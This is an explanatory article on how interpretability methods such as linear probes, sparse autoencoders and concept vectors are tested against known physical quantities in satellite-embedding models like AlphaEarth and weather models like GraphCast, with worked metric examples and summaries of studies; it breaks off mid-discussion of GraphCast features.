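# Testing interpretability methods on Earth, weather and physics models with known physical quantities

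## Earth and weather models, physical reference data, and three ways to read a network

A neural network turns an input, such as a sentence or a satellite image, into an output through a series of layers, each of which represents the input as a list of numbers called activations. Researchers use interpretability methods to work out what these numbers mean. They might conclude, for example, that a particular direction in the activations represents a concept such as the past tense or tropical forest. For most networks, they can't check such a conclusion against an independent answer, because they don't know beforehand what the network represents or in what form.

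Researchers who work on language models use a substitute for physical reference data. *Decomposing Earth Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (Benson, Yang and Reichstein, 2026) describes the common procedure. A second language model describes an internal feature based on passages where the feature is active, and the researchers score the description by how well it predicts the feature's activity on new text. Another network judges the description, and the procedure uses no physical measurements.

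Networks for physical data allow a stricter check because researchers can measure, compute or simulate quantities such as the greenness of a field or the air pressure at the centre of a typhoon without using the network. The check is still only partial, since knowing a quantity's value at a place and time doesn't show whether the network uses that quantity. MacMillan and Ouellette (2025), in *Towards mechanistic understanding in a data-driven weather model*, add that specialists disagree over what counts as a coherent structure in a moving fluid. Some define it by the transport of material, others by its predictability.

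### Two families of models

Most of these models are foundation models. *Earth Embeddings* (Stewart, Fang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term in its usual sense, for a large network that developers train once on broad data and others then adapt to many tasks.

One family of models turns satellite records of the land surface into embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent an input. The records are mostly optical images from the Sentinel-2 and Landsat satellites, which measure reflected sunlight in several wavelength bands, and radar from Sentinel-1, which works through cloud. Google's AlphaEarth (Brown, Kazmierski and colleagues, 2025, *AlphaEarth Foundations*) condenses a year of such records into 64 numbers for every 10-metre pixel, using data from the pixel and its surroundings. Tessera (Jaffer, Feng and colleagues, 2025, *TESSERA*) gives 128 numbers per pixel and ignores neighbouring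 pixels. It was trained to produce matching embeddings from two random sets of 40 observation dates drawn from one pixel's year. Prithvi-EO-2.0, from IBM, NASA and partners (Szwarcman, Roy and colleagues, 2024, *Prithvi-EO-2.0*), takes a sequence of four images at 30-metre resolution, one to six months apart, and learned by filling in hidden patches. OlmoEarth, from the Allen Institute for AI (Herzog, Bastani and colleagues, 2025, *OlmoEarth*), also learned by filling in hidden patches, but it predicts a compressed version of each patch instead of its pixels.

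The other family forecasts the weather. *GraphCast* (Lam, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, 2022) presents a model that predicts the global weather six hours ahead from the current state and the state six hours earlier. Feeding the predictions back in extends the forecast to ten days. Each state has 227 values at each of about a million grid points, which are some 28 km apart at the equator. Five of the values describe the surface, and six describe each of 37 pressure levels above it. GraphCast passes information over a mesh of 40,962 nodes in 16 successive layers. Every node has a vector of numbers at every layer, and interpretability methods can analyze these vectors. Aurora, from Microsoft, has 1.3 billion parameters, about 35 times as many as GraphCast. Bodnar, Bruinsma and colleagues (2024), in *A Foundation Model for the Earth System*, trained it on more than a million hours of forecasts,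 climate simulations and reconstructions of past weather, then adapted it to air quality, ocean waves and cyclone tracks. It also forecasts in six-hour steps. *MAUSAM* (2025), an assessment of AI forecasts of the South Asian monsoon, lists Aurora's weather outputs as temperature, wind and pressure at the surface, and temperature, wind, humidity and geopotential (roughly, the height of a pressure level) at 13 levels.

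The data used to train a model can differ from the data it receives when it runs, which affects what a later test can show. *Earth Embeddings as Products* (Fang, Stewart and colleagues, 2026) tabulates both kinds of data for the published embedding datasets. The difference is most extreme for AlphaEarth, which runs on images and radar alone, but whose embeddings also had to reproduce many other records in training, including monthly air temperature, rainfall and surface pressure. Benson and colleagues also list land-surface temperature from the MODIS satellite sensor among these records, but it does not appear in the table of sources published by Brown and colleagues.

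| Model | Input when it runs | Further data used only in training | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaEarth | Sentinel-1 radar; Sentinel-2 and Landsat images, including a thermal band | Climate records, laser-measured tree heights, elevation, gravity-based water storage, land cover, a second radar, text | 64 numbers per 10 m pixel and year |
| Tessera | One pixel's yearly series from Sentinel-1 and Sentinel-2 | None | 128 numbers per 10 m pixel and year |
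| Prithvi-EO-2.0 | Four images in six bands; in some versions also date and location | None | Embeddings of image patches |
| OlmoEarth | Sentinel-1, Sentinel-2 and Landsat series | Maps of land cover, crops, elevation, canopy height and OpenStreetMap features | Embeddings of image patches |
| GraphCast | Two weather states, six hours apart | None | Weather six hours later |
| Aurora | Gridded atmospheric variables | None | Weather six hours later |

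### The physical quantities

Vegetation indices are the simplest quantities to look for, since a pocket calculator suffices to compute them. Chlorophyll absorbs visible light for photosynthesis, while the cell structure of a leaf strongly reflects near-infrared light (NIR), as NASA's *Measuring Vegetation (NDVI & EVI)* explains. The normalized difference vegetation index expresses that contrast as one number. NASA writes it with visible light in general; USGS's *Landsat Normalized Difference Vegetation Index*, from the US Geological Survey, uses the red band:

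NDVI = (NIR − red) / (NIR + red)

Each term is a reflectance, the fraction of sunlight in that band that the ground reflects. NASA gives index values of 0.1 or below for rock, sand and snow, 0.2 to 0.3 for shrub and grassland, and 0.6 to 0.8 for rainforest. The index saturates over very dense forest, where more leaves barely change it.

The normalized difference moisture index replaces red with shortwave infrared (SWIR), which liquid water absorbs. USGS's *Normalized Difference Moisture Index* gives its purpose as determining the water content of vegetation:

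NDMI = (NIR − SWIR) / (NIR + SWIR)

*On the terminology of the spectral vegetation index (NIR – SWIR)/(NIR + SWIR)*, a review in the International Journal of Remote Sensing, lists NDWI, NDII and LSWI among the other names for the same formula.

A pixel with reflectances of 0.45 in near infrared, 0.05 in red and 0.20 in shortwave infrared has an NDVI of 0.40/0.50 = 0.80, which means dense green vegetation, and an NDMI of 0.25/0.65, or about 0.38. If the leaves dry out and the shortwave reflectance rises to 0.30 while the other two stay the same, NDMI falls to 0.15/0.75 = 0.20 and NDVI does not change. Across real landscapes, however, green places are often moist, and both formulas contain the near-infrared term. A method that appears to have found one index may therefore have found the other.

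Soil moisture is the water held in the upper ground, usually given as a share of the soil's volume. Optical satellites detect it only indirectly, through the colour of bare soil or the state of the plants, while radar echoes respond to it more directly. Surface temperature is the temperature of the ground or canopy, which satellites infer from thermal infrared radiation. It can differ by many degrees from the air temperature two metres up, which weather models use, so researchers have to specify which one they are testing. Mean sea level pressure is the air pressure a place would have if it lay at sea level, which makes mountains and coasts comparable. A tropical cyclone appears on a pressure map as a deep, narrow minimum, and Bodnar and colleagues locate storm centres in Aurora's forecasts by searching for that minimum.

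### Four kinds of ground truth

Ground truth is the independent value that researchers compare with what a method reads out of a network. Most of these values are less certain than the term implies, and how much a match proves depends on where the value came from.

NDVI and NDMI can be calculated exactly from the model's input, because all four land models receive the red, near-infrared and shortwave bands. This makes the indices a good test of the method, since a failed reading means that either the method missed the information or the network discarded it. A successful reading is little evidence of learning, because information can pass through an untrained network. Herzog and colleagues rely on a similar effect in OlmoEarth, which learns to predict compressed patches made by random projections of the raw data. These projections are never updated, but they preserve enough information for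 the patches to be useful targets.

Reanalysis covers quantities that the images do not contain. It is a gridded history of the atmosphere that combines past observations with a physics-based weather model. The standard one, ERA5, comes from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. It has a value for every place and hour, but where there is no weather station, that value is largely the physics model's estimate. Lam and colleagues left rainfall out of their evaluation of GraphCast because ERA5 has known biases there. They also had to allow for its timing, since an ERA5 value for midnight UTC draws on observations from up to nine hours later. The grid is coarse for land models. ERA5-Land, the version that AlphaEarth's developers used, has cells about 11 km wide, each covering more than a million 10-metre pixels, so agreement with it cannot establish that an embedding captures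 local differences in temperature.

What a match with reference data shows depends on how the model was trained. Air temperature from ERA5-Land was one of AlphaEarth's training targets, so a match there mostly confirms that the training worked. Tessera was trained without climate data, so a match must come from the images, or from something that varies with both climate and images, such as vegetation. GraphCast takes in ERA5 data and predicts it, so sea level pressure read from its inner layers is a quantity in both its input and its output.

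People supply the third kind of ground truth, by marking storms on weather maps or recording what grows in a field. Their labels can cover concepts that have no agreed formula, such as "tropical cyclone" and "oil palm plantation", which are categories of human judgment. A match shows that something in the network corresponds to such a category, but not that the network represents the physics behind it. The labels also contain errors, and the labellers are not always specialists. The cyclone masks that MacMillan and Ouellette used, for example, came from a crowdsourced project. Many land-cover maps are themselves the output of machine-learning systems working from satellite images, so a model that agrees with them may share their mistakes. Benson and colleagues found that their reference maps partly contradict one another, so they merged similar classes into 20 broad groups.

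Finally, in a simulator, the experimenter chooses the true value. For example, a radiative transfer model computes how light passes through and reflects from vegetation and soil on its way to a sensor, and its user can change the leaf water content while holding everything else constant. Observational data do not allow this, because in nature a wetter leaf usually also belongs to a different plant in a different climate. However, the true value is certain only for the simulated scene, and the simulator cannot show whether a network treats real images in the same way.

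### The linear probe

A linear probe is a regression on a network's internal numbers. The researcher runs the network on many inputs without altering it, collects the vector x that it produces for each, and looks up the known value y of some quantity. Least squares then yields the weights w and the constant b that make

ŷ = w·x + b

as close to y as possible, and the researcher checks the prediction ŷ on inputs that played no part in the fit. For a yes-or-no property the probe outputs a probability, p = σ(w·x + b), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1.

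The probe is limited to a weighted sum because a more flexible one could compute the quantity itself from raw inputs, and the result would then describe the probe rather than the network. A linear probe succeeds only if the network already encodes the quantity along a direction, or nearly so. NDVI, for example, is a ratio, so no weighted sum of the raw bands equals it everywhere, although one can come close over a narrow range of landscapes.

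Probes are also used as benchmarks. Brown and colleagues and Herzog and colleagues both fit linear layers to embeddings to rank models by their usefulness for mapping. A high score means that the embedding predicts the quantity well, but does not establish that the model represents it. One reason is spatial autocorrelation, the tendency of nearby places to have similar values. If training and test points are close together, a probe can score well using features that only identify the neighbourhood. Brown and colleagues kept their sample points at least 1.28 km apart, which removes the closest neighbours but still leaves training and test points in the same regions.

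### The sparse autoencoder

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to ask for. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) starts without any labels. It rewrites each vector x as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. With slightly simplified symbols, the version that Benson and colleagues use is

z = S(E x + c)

x̂ = D z + b

L = ‖x − x̂‖²

The first line is the encoder. The matrix E and the constants c turn x into a much longer list of numbers, and the sparsity rule S then sets most of them to zero, leaving the code z. The second line is the decoder, which rebuilds an approximation x̂ from z. Training adjusts E, c, D and b to reduce the loss L, the squared error between x and x̂. Each column of D is one direction in the dictionary. A feature is one of these directions together with its activation, the corresponding entry of z.

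Sparsity rules differ in how they limit the number of active directions. TopK, which MacMillan and Ouellette applied to GraphCast, keeps the k largest activations for each input and sets the rest to zero. Their main dictionary has 4,096 directions, of which 32 may be active at one mesh node. BatchTopK fixes the average number of active directions over a batch, so a complicated pixel can use more than a plain one. An older rule adds a penalty on activation size to the loss, without fixing the number of active directions. The reference models of Benson and colleagues have 1,024 directions for AlphaEarth's 64 dimensions, with about 16 active per pixel.

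A toy case shows why the dictionary is so large. Suppose x = (1.2, 1.6), b is zero and only one feature can be active. If the dictionary holds only the two axes, (1, 0) and (0, 1), the best choice is the second with activation 1.6, which leaves a squared error of 1.2² = 1.44. With a third direction, (0.6, 0.8), an activation of 2 rebuilds x exactly. If many pixels in the data lie along (0.6, 0.8), training can reduce the error by placing a direction there. Researchers hope that each such direction matches a single concept, which would make the features monosemantic. A polysemantic feature responds to several unrelated concepts.

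However, the loss doesn't refer to concepts. Researchers name the features afterwards by comparing each one's activations with ground truth, and in a dictionary of a thousand entries, some will match something by chance. Benson and colleagues therefore also trained a frozen-decoder baseline, an SAE whose dictionary D is random and fixed, so that only the encoder learns. A score that this baseline also reaches is not evidence of a learned dictionary.

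### The concept vector

A concept vector is a direction in embedding space along which a named property increases. The simplest recipe takes the average embedding of examples with the property and subtracts the average of examples without it:

v = mean(x with the property) − mean(x without it)

The product v·x then ranks new inputs by how far they lie along the direction, and adding a multiple of v to an embedding should produce the embedding of a place with more of the property. The method assumes that this arithmetic is meaningful. Google states in its catalogue entry for the AlphaEarth dataset that the embeddings keep their meaning under vector arithmetic and that the 64 axes are "not independently interpretable". If so, a property would have to be a direction across many axes.

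Some researchers use the weights w of a linear probe as a concept vector, but these can point in a different direction from the difference of averages. For example, in an embedding of two numbers, the first might be the property (0 or 1) plus some disturbance such as haze, and the second the haze alone. The best probe subtracts the second number from the first, with weights (1, −1), and recovers the property perfectly. Only the difference of averages, (1, 0), describes how the embedding changes when the property changes, because the probe's second weight is there to cancel the haze. A large probe weight on a dimension is therefore weak evidence that the dimension is related to the property.

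### R², F1 and AUROC

For continuous quantities the usual score is R², the share of the variation that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − Σ(y − ŷ)² / Σ(y − ȳ)²

where ȳ is the average of the true values. Suppose three pixels have an NDVI of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8, and a probe predicts 0.3, 0.5 and 0.7. The squared errors add up to 0.02 and the squared deviations from the average to 0.18, so R² is about 0.89. Perfect prediction gives 1, and predicting the average every time gives 0. Now keep the same errors and move to three forest pixels with true values of 0.70, 0.75 and 0.80. The deviations add up to only 0.005, and R² drops to −3. A high R² on a global sample can therefore coexist with useless predictions inside any one biome.

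F1 suits rare events. It combines precision, the share of alarms that are correct, with recall, the share of real events that raise an alarm:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

If ten mesh nodes lie inside a cyclone and a detector flags twelve nodes, six of them correctly, precision is 0.5, recall is 0.6 and F1 is about 0.55. Accuracy would be misleading here because nodes outside cyclones outnumber those inside by about 10,000 to one in MacMillan and Ouellette's data. A detector that flags no nodes would be 99.99% accurate, but its recall would be zero, and its F1 would also be zero by convention.

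AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, can be computed without choosing an alarm threshold. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen positive example scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. For example, a feature might have activations of 0.9 and 0.4 on two cropland pixels, and 0.5 and 0.1 on two non-cropland pixels. The cropland pixel has the higher activation in three of the four possible cropland/non-cropland pairs, so AUROC is 0.75, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

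Benson and colleagues count a feature as aligned with a class when its AUROC is at least 0.65 or at most 0.35, since a feature that is inactive on a class also identifies it. Ties strongly affect the AUROC of sparse features. If a feature is active on 30% of cropland pixels and nowhere else, those pixels rank above all non-cropland pixels, while the other 70% tie and count half, giving an AUROC of 0.30 + 0.35 = 0.65. The feature only just reaches the threshold even though it has no false positives. AUROC also doesn't depend on how rare the positives are, so a cyclone feature can have a high AUROC and a poor F1 on the same data.

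## The case that simple probes recover physical variables from satellite embeddings

A linear probe only computes a weighted sum of the values in an embedding. If it predicts soil moisture at locations that weren't used to fit it, the embedding must already contain information about soil moisture in an accessible form. This argument doesn't depend on knowing how the network works or what each value in the embedding means.

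Developers publish embeddings so that hydrologists or agronomists with few field measurements can fit a small model instead of training a large one. These users benefit most from variables that a simple regression can retrieve. In *NeuCo-Bench*, Vinge, Wittmann and colleagues (2025) replaced linear probes with small neural networks on tasks such as estimating biomass and cloud cover. The networks improved results little for the best embeddings and more for the weaker ones, which suggests that users of a good embedding have little need for a nonlinear model.

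### AlphaEarth and 26 environmental variables

The test with the most data is *Physically Interpretable AlphaEarth Foundation Model Embeddings Enable LLM-Based Land Surface Intelligence* (Rahman, 2026). Rahman sampled AlphaEarth's 64-number embeddings at a scale of 1 km, at points about 2.75 km apart across the continental United States, for every year from 2017 to 2023. This gave about 12.1 million samples, each paired with values for 26 environmental variables from other datasets.

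To study single dimensions, Rahman computed Spearman's rank correlation ρ, which is 1 when a dimension and a variable always rise together and −1 when one always falls as the other rises. To study the whole vector, Rahman trained two models on all 64 dimensions. One was a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. The other was a transformer, the type of network behind language models, which predicted all 26 variables at once and used attention to combine the dimensions. The random forest's scores on held-out samples range from nearly perfect to nearly useless:

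| Variable | Reference data and their grid | R² |
|---|---|---|
| Mean air temperature | PRISM, a US climate dataset, 4 km | 0.97 |
| Dew point | PRISM, 4 km | 0.97 |
| Daytime surface temperature | MODIS satellite sensor, 1 km | 0.96 |
| Elevation | Space Shuttle radar, 30 m | 0.96 |
| NDVI, annual mean | MODIS, 1 km | 0.94 |
| Evapotranspiration | ERA5-Land, 11 km | 0.90 |
| Annual rainfall | PRISM, 4 km | 0.83 |
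| Soil moisture | ERA5-Land, 11 km | 0.80 |
| Rainfall in the wettest month | PRISM, 4 km | 0.63 |
| Night lights | VIIRS satellite sensor, 500 m | 0.58 |
| Population density | Gridded census data, 1 km | 0.56 |
| Aspect (the direction a slope faces) | Space Shuttle radar, 30 m | 0.30 |
| Flow accumulation (the land draining through a point) | HydroSHEDS river data, 500 m | 0.15 |

Twelve of the 26 variables score above 0.90. The transformer does better on all 26 and raises annual rainfall from 0.83 to 0.92. Rahman attributes the two lowest scores to the 1 km scale, which is too coarse to capture the orientation of a hillside (its aspect) or the shape of a catchment. Aspect would be an awkward target at any scale because it is a compass angle, and 359° and 1° are almost the same direction despite being very different numbers.

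Rahman also checked whether the models had only learned to recognize neighbourhoods. When the training and test samples came from different 2° by 2° blocks, the transformer's R² fell by 0.017 on average, and by 0.083 for runoff, the worst case. But the blocks are only roughly 200 km across, so the training and test sets still share the continent's broad climate pattern. The correlations between embedding dimensions and physical variables were nearly the same in all seven years, which is less surprising, since terrain and climate change little in that time.

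The scores show that the embedding contains a lot of information about these variables, but they do not come from linear probes. Rank correlation compares each variable with one embedding dimension at a time, and the random forest and the transformer can both fit nonlinear relationships. Some of the highest-scoring variables, including elevation and air temperature, are also ones that AlphaEarth was trained to reproduce.

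Results also depend on the reference data. For evapotranspiration, the water that soil and plants release into the air, Brown and colleagues obtained an R² of only 0.58 in their own evaluation of AlphaEarth, although every other method they tried stayed below 0.2. Rahman's 0.90 is for ERA5-Land's evapotranspiration estimates, which a physics model computes on a coarse grid. In *Earth Observation Foundation Models for Terrestrial Ecohydrology*, a review of these models for research on water and vegetation, Yu, Peng and colleagues (2026) warn that agreement with a model-derived product shows only that the embedding matches that product. To show that an embedding recovers evapotranspiration itself, researchers would need reference measurements that match the embedding in scale and timing.

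### 272 descriptors of Moroccan fields

The linear-probe evidence for AlphaEarth comes from farmland in six regions of Morocco. In *Assessing the Physical Interpretability of AlphaEarth Foundation Embeddings*, El Moussaoui, El Hachimi and colleagues (2026) used field parcels that survey teams had mapped. For each parcel, they collected 36 monthly values of 34 satellite variables: reflectance bands, spectral indices such as NDVI and NDMI, and radar measurements. They reduced each monthly series to eight descriptors, including its average, minimum, maximum and time of peak, which gave 272 targets.

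They tried to predict each target from the 64 numbers in two ways, with a random forest and with ridge regression. Ridge regression is a linear probe with a penalty on large weights. It minimizes

Σ(y − ŷ)² + λ Σ wⱼ²

where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Without it, a probe can give two similar dimensions huge weights of opposite sign, which fit the training data slightly better and fail on new data.

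Ridge regression beat the random forest for 30 of the 32 averages that remained after the researchers excluded two numerically unstable indices. R² was 0.93 for average NDMI from Landsat and for the average shortwave infrared bands, and 0.85 to 0.92 for the radar measurements. For average NDVI, it was 0.91 from Landsat and 0.90 from Sentinel-2 (one table in the paper prints 0.20 for the latter, apparently an error). A weighted sum of AlphaEarth's embedding values therefore predicts these averages about as well as more complicated methods do.

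The results get steadily worse for descriptors that depend on how a field changes over time:

| Descriptor of the monthly series | Median R² |
|---|---|
| Average | 0.90 |
| 10th percentile | 0.85 |
| 90th percentile | 0.81 |
| Minimum | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation | 0.73 |
| Amplitude (maximum minus minimum) | 0.63 |
| Time of the peak | 0.20 |

So the embedding captures how green or moist a field usually is, but it is a poor guide to when the field is greenest. El Moussaoui and colleagues think the annual summary blurs seasonal timing, which may be one reason the full monthly series classified land cover more accurately than the embeddings did (94.4% against 90.2%). But the timing target may exaggerate the weakness, because it is the greenest of 36 months over three years, and an annual embedding can hardly show which of those years was greenest.

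The number 272 also overstates how many distinct quantities the probes recover. Weighted sums of 64 numbers can exactly reproduce at most 64 quantities that vary independently. The study gets good scores on far more than 64 because its targets overlap. For example, NDVI appears once from each optical satellite, and a field with a high average usually has a high 90th percentile too. All the targets also come from satellites whose data AlphaEarth takes as input, so the scores measure how much of that input the embeddings retain.

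### Weather variables outside the training data

A stronger test uses variables that a model neither received nor had to predict. Mocharla and Patel (2026), in *Probing Geospatial SSL Representations with Environmental Signals*, applied this test to eleven models trained on images by self-supervised learning (SSL), which means without human labels. They matched Sentinel-2 images from around the world with ERA5 values of temperature, precipitation, solar radiation, surface pressure and upper-soil water content for the same place and day. They gave the models only the images, even when a model had been trained with extra inputs such as metadata.

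They trained two probes, a ridge regression and a multilayer perceptron (MLP), on about 50,000 images and tested them on other images. The MLP is a small neural network that can also find nonlinear relationships. The scores below are averages over the five variables.

| Model | Linear R² | MLP R² |
|---|---|---|
| TerraMind | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| DINO | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| CROMA | 0.49 | 0.49 |
| DINOv3, satellite version | 0.46 | 0.52 |
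| Prithvi-EO-2.0 | 0.38 | 0.62 |
| Prithvi, first version | 0.36 | 0.39 |
| DOFA | 0.35 | 0.39 |
| RemoteCLIP | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| MoCo | −0.07 | −0.07 |
| MAE | −0.43 | −0.18 |
| ScaleMAE | −0.44 | −0.17 |

Comparing the two columns distinguishes information that is easy to extract from information that is only present. TerraMind's two scores are almost equal, so a weighted sum can recover the weather information in its embedding. In Prithvi-EO-2.0, the small network finds much more than the linear probe does. As a result, Prithvi-EO-2.0 ranks well below CROMA when only linear probes are used, but well above it when only small networks are used.

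DINO, MoCo and MAE allow the cleanest comparison because they were trained on the same images under the same conditions, with different objectives. They perform similarly on ordinary mapping tasks, but only DINO's embeddings predict the ERA5 variables well. As a control, Mocharla and Patel shuffled the ERA5 values among the images, which broke any link between the two, and retrained the probes. DINO's probes scored far higher on the true values than on the shuffled ones, while those for MoCo and MAE scored only slightly higher.

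Some of the difference in scores between models may come from the probe, because the main comparison used the same ridge penalty for all of them. A fixed penalty affects embeddings with small values more, because they need larger weights to give the same prediction. The choice of layer may also matter. Romero, Lv and Karimzadeh (2026), in *How do Self-Supervised Remote Sensing Vision Models Transfer to Downstream Tasks?*, found that information relevant to a task is usually easier to read from a model's middle layers than from its final embedding. Mocharla and Patel probed the final layer, so a low score does not mean that the network never represented the variable.

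Models with higher linear scores also tended to do better at agricultural mapping (rank correlation 0.75) and at mapping floods and burn scars (0.68). The correlations for the MLP scores were lower, at 0.63 and 0.58. This fits the idea that accessible information matters most in practice, but with at most eleven models, the difference could easily be chance.

The satellite version of DINOv3 complicates the simple argument because it takes in only red, green and blue light, yet it has a higher MLP score than CROMA and DOFA, which learned from many more bands. Colour images contain no direct measurement of air pressure or soil water, so the probe must be relying on visible landscape features that correlate with them, such as vegetation or mountains. Surface pressure, unlike pressure at sea level, depends mostly on altitude. Mocharla and Patel therefore describe the relationships between the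 embeddings and the weather as statistical associations.

### Single dimensions

All these results concern whole vectors. Rahman also gives physical labels to individual dimensions, but the evidence for those labels is much weaker. Of the 64 dimensions, 34 have a rank correlation stronger than 0.5 with at least one variable, and six have one stronger than 0.7. Dimension A57, for example, has a correlation of 0.78 with annual rainfall, but also 0.76 with leaf area, 0.74 with dew point and −0.70 with elevation, so several other labels would fit it almost as well as "rainfall".

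The labels also depend on the method. Rank correlation and the random forest give the same main variable for only 11 of the 64 dimensions. By the paper's count, all three methods agree on none of the dimensions, although Rahman writes in the abstract that the strongest relationships converge across all three. It is also unclear whether the labels hold from one region to another. Rahman's main vegetation dimension in the United States is A48, but El Moussaoui and colleagues found that NDVI in Morocco correlates most strongly with A49.

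In *What on Earth Is AlphaEarth?*, Benavides-Martínez, Guthrie and colleagues (2026) make a more careful case for single dimensions. They ran more than 130,000 experiments on regions around the world. In each, they trained a classifier built from decision trees to separate one type of land cover, such as water or cropland, from all the others. They then ranked the embedding's 64 dimensions by their importance to that classifier. To find the smallest number that kept 98% of the full embedding's performance, they retrained the classifier with only the top dimension, then the top two, and so on up to 30. Water needed two dimensions, mangroves four, built-up land five, cropland eight and shrubland twelve.

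From this they sorted the dimensions by role. Twenty are "specialists", needed for a single type of land cover, and 23 are "generalists", which several types share. The remaining 21 were not needed for any type, so they have no interpretation yet. (These researchers number the dimensions from A01 to A64, while Rahman counts from A00 to A63, so the same label need not refer to the same dimension.)

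The small numbers make AlphaEarth look more neatly organized than it probably is. Each experiment ranked the dimensions separately, and A64, the specialist for water, was among the two most important in only about 14% of the experiments on water. Two dimensions may well be enough to find the water in a particular region, but the pair usually differs between experiments. Importance scores from decision trees can also vary a lot when dimensions carry overlapping information, because a tree that has already used one gains little from the other.

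van der Plas, Bakermans and Athanasiadis (2026), in *NeurEO*, borrowed their methods from neuroscience, where researchers work out what a brain cell responds to by averaging the stimuli that were present when it fired. The counterpart here is a map. They took AlphaEarth embeddings for 100 sites in the United Kingdom, each 1.28 km across, together with maps of elevation and nine types of land cover. For every pixel they cut out the surrounding 21 by 21 pixels of, say, the tree map, multiplied this window by the pixel's value on one embedding dimension, and averaged the results. If the dimension simply responds to trees, the average has its peak in the middle. A peak to one side means that the dimension responds to trees lying in a certain direction.

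Dimension 47 has high values on water and at the northern edges of woods, and low values at their southern edges. Shade may explain this, though the researchers do not test it. In Britain the sun is in the south, so a wood shades the ground beyond its northern edge, and shaded ground is dark, like water. Someone who compared this dimension only with a water map would have called it a water dimension, which is only partly right.

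The same researchers also reversed the usual probe, predicting the embedding from the maps. Elevation and the nine land-cover maps together explained an average of 46% of the variation in each embedding dimension. The researchers then used canonical correlation analysis, which finds the combinations of embedding dimensions that most closely match combinations of maps. The ten best-matching combinations of dimensions accounted for 60% of the embedding's variation. That variation lies along directions related to the maps, but the maps don't necessarily explain all of it.

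### How a variable can be spread out and still be readable

A single dimension can be a poor guide to a variable even when a linear probe recovers that variable almost perfectly. *Earth embeddings are decomposable records of the land surface* (Young and Keshav, 2026) gives an example from Tessera. The burn scar from California's 2021 Dixie Fire is plainly visible in the embeddings, and a linear probe can detect it, but it is spread over many of the 128 dimensions, none of which corresponds to the fire. The low and high values of one dimension can also correspond to different types of land cover. On a tile in Iowa, the pixels with the lowest values on one Tessera dimension were 93% corn, while those with the highest values were 68% developed land.

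The arithmetic is simple. Suppose a moisture value y, with a variance of 1, contributes a little to each of 64 dimensions:

xᵢ = y/8 + eᵢ

Here eᵢ stands for everything else that affects dimension i. We assume that the eᵢ are independent of y and of one another, and that each has a variance of 1/16. The moisture part of a dimension has a variance of 1/64, so moisture accounts for (1/64) / (1/64 + 1/16) = 20% of the variation in any one dimension. Inspecting the dimensions one by one would therefore not identify any of them as a moisture dimension.

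Now add up all 64 dimensions and divide by 8:

(x₁ + … + x₆₄)/8 = y + (e₁ + … + e₆₄)/8

The moisture contributions add up to exactly y, while the disturbances partly cancel, leaving a combined variance of only 1/16. A linear probe on the whole vector therefore reaches an R² of 1 / (1 + 1/16), or about 0.94. In a real embedding, the disturbances are mostly other properties of the land and are not independent, so the probe needs unequal weights to cancel them.

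More generally, there is no reason to expect one variable per dimension just because a linear probe is accurate, since its accuracy cannot show that the original axes have any special meaning. Rotating all the embeddings together in their 64-dimensional space changes the values in each dimension, and a label such as "rainfall" may no longer fit any of them. But the distances between embeddings stay the same, and a linear probe whose weights are rotated in the same way makes exactly the same predictions.

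### What the researchers conclude

The researchers agree that physical information can be recovered from the whole embedding, but disagree about whether its individual dimensions have specific meanings. Rahman concludes that individual dimensions map onto specific properties of the land, and used this mapping to build a question-answering system. The system gives a language model the labels of a location's dimensions, and other language models rated its answers at 3.74 out of 5 on average. However, it also supplies the actual environmental data for the location, so the rating is weak evidence that the labels are right. El Moussaoui and colleagues reject the idea that each dimension corresponds to one property, and claim only that physical information is recoverable from the embedding. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues take a middle position and describe their interpretations as approximations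 that depend on the task.

Most of the limits these researchers state concern coverage. Rahman's results are for the continental United States, and van der Plas and colleagues call their British dataset a small proof of concept. Benavides-Martínez and colleagues expect that a dimension's role may shift within a single region, and they have not yet checked their interpretations against physical variables. Mocharla and Patel describe their analysis as "associative rather than causal", a limit that applies to every probe described here.

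## The case that sparse autoencoders find physical features without labels

Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) are trained without labels, so unlike linear probes, they might reveal physical properties that nobody thought to test. If an SAE feature is active inside tropical cyclones and almost nowhere else, labels can't have produced it. The natural explanation is that the network had already learned to represent cyclones as a distinct component of its activations, and the SAE found that component.

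When researchers come to name the features, however, an SAE depends on ground truth as much as a probe does.

### A dictionary for GraphCast

The main evidence comes from MacMillan and Ouellette. They used GraphCast to predict one step ahead from weather states at six-hour intervals from 1979 to 2019. For each prediction, they recorded the 512 numbers at each of the 40,962 mesh nodes, which gave 2.39 billion vectors per layer. They focused on layer 8 of 16 and trained dictionaries of 2,048 to 16,384 features, with 16 to 256 active at a time. Their main dictionary, with 4,096 features and 32 active, turns each node's 512 numbers into a list eight times as long, with more than 99% of its entries zero.

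The SAE processes each node's vector separately and receives no map, date or information about neighbouring nodes. A feature that forms a coherent shape on the globe, such as a compact storm or a long band of rain, does so because GraphCast produced similar vectors at the nodes in that shape.

Large dictionaries often contain dead features, which are never active and therefore stop learning. MacMillan and Ouellette counted a feature as dead if it had not been active for five million vectors. To revive dead features, they added a second loss term that trains them to reconstruct what the active ones miss. Even so, some of their largest and sparsest dictionaries never had all their features in use.

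### Days, seasons and sea ice

To sort the features without labels, MacMillan and Ouellette averaged each feature's activation over the globe and computed the power spectrum of the resulting time series, which shows how strongly it repeats at each period. The average spectrum has peaks at half a day, a day, half a year and a year. The half-day and half-year peaks arise because the same phenomenon can occur in two parts of the world at different times. For example, a feature active over rainforests in the daytime responds first on one continent and then on another, and a feature for winter winds near the poles is active once a year in each hemisphere.

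A GraphCast with random weights also produces the cycles, so they are weak evidence of learning. But many individual features look like recognizable weather. Feature 3614 follows the intertropical convergence zone, the belt of heavy rain near the equator, and feature 2359 is active in unusually dry areas of the ocean. Feature 342 is active over deserts in the early morning, and feature 356 over rainforests, mainly the Amazon, during the day. Feature 655 seems to represent the heating of desert surfaces and shifts with the seasons.

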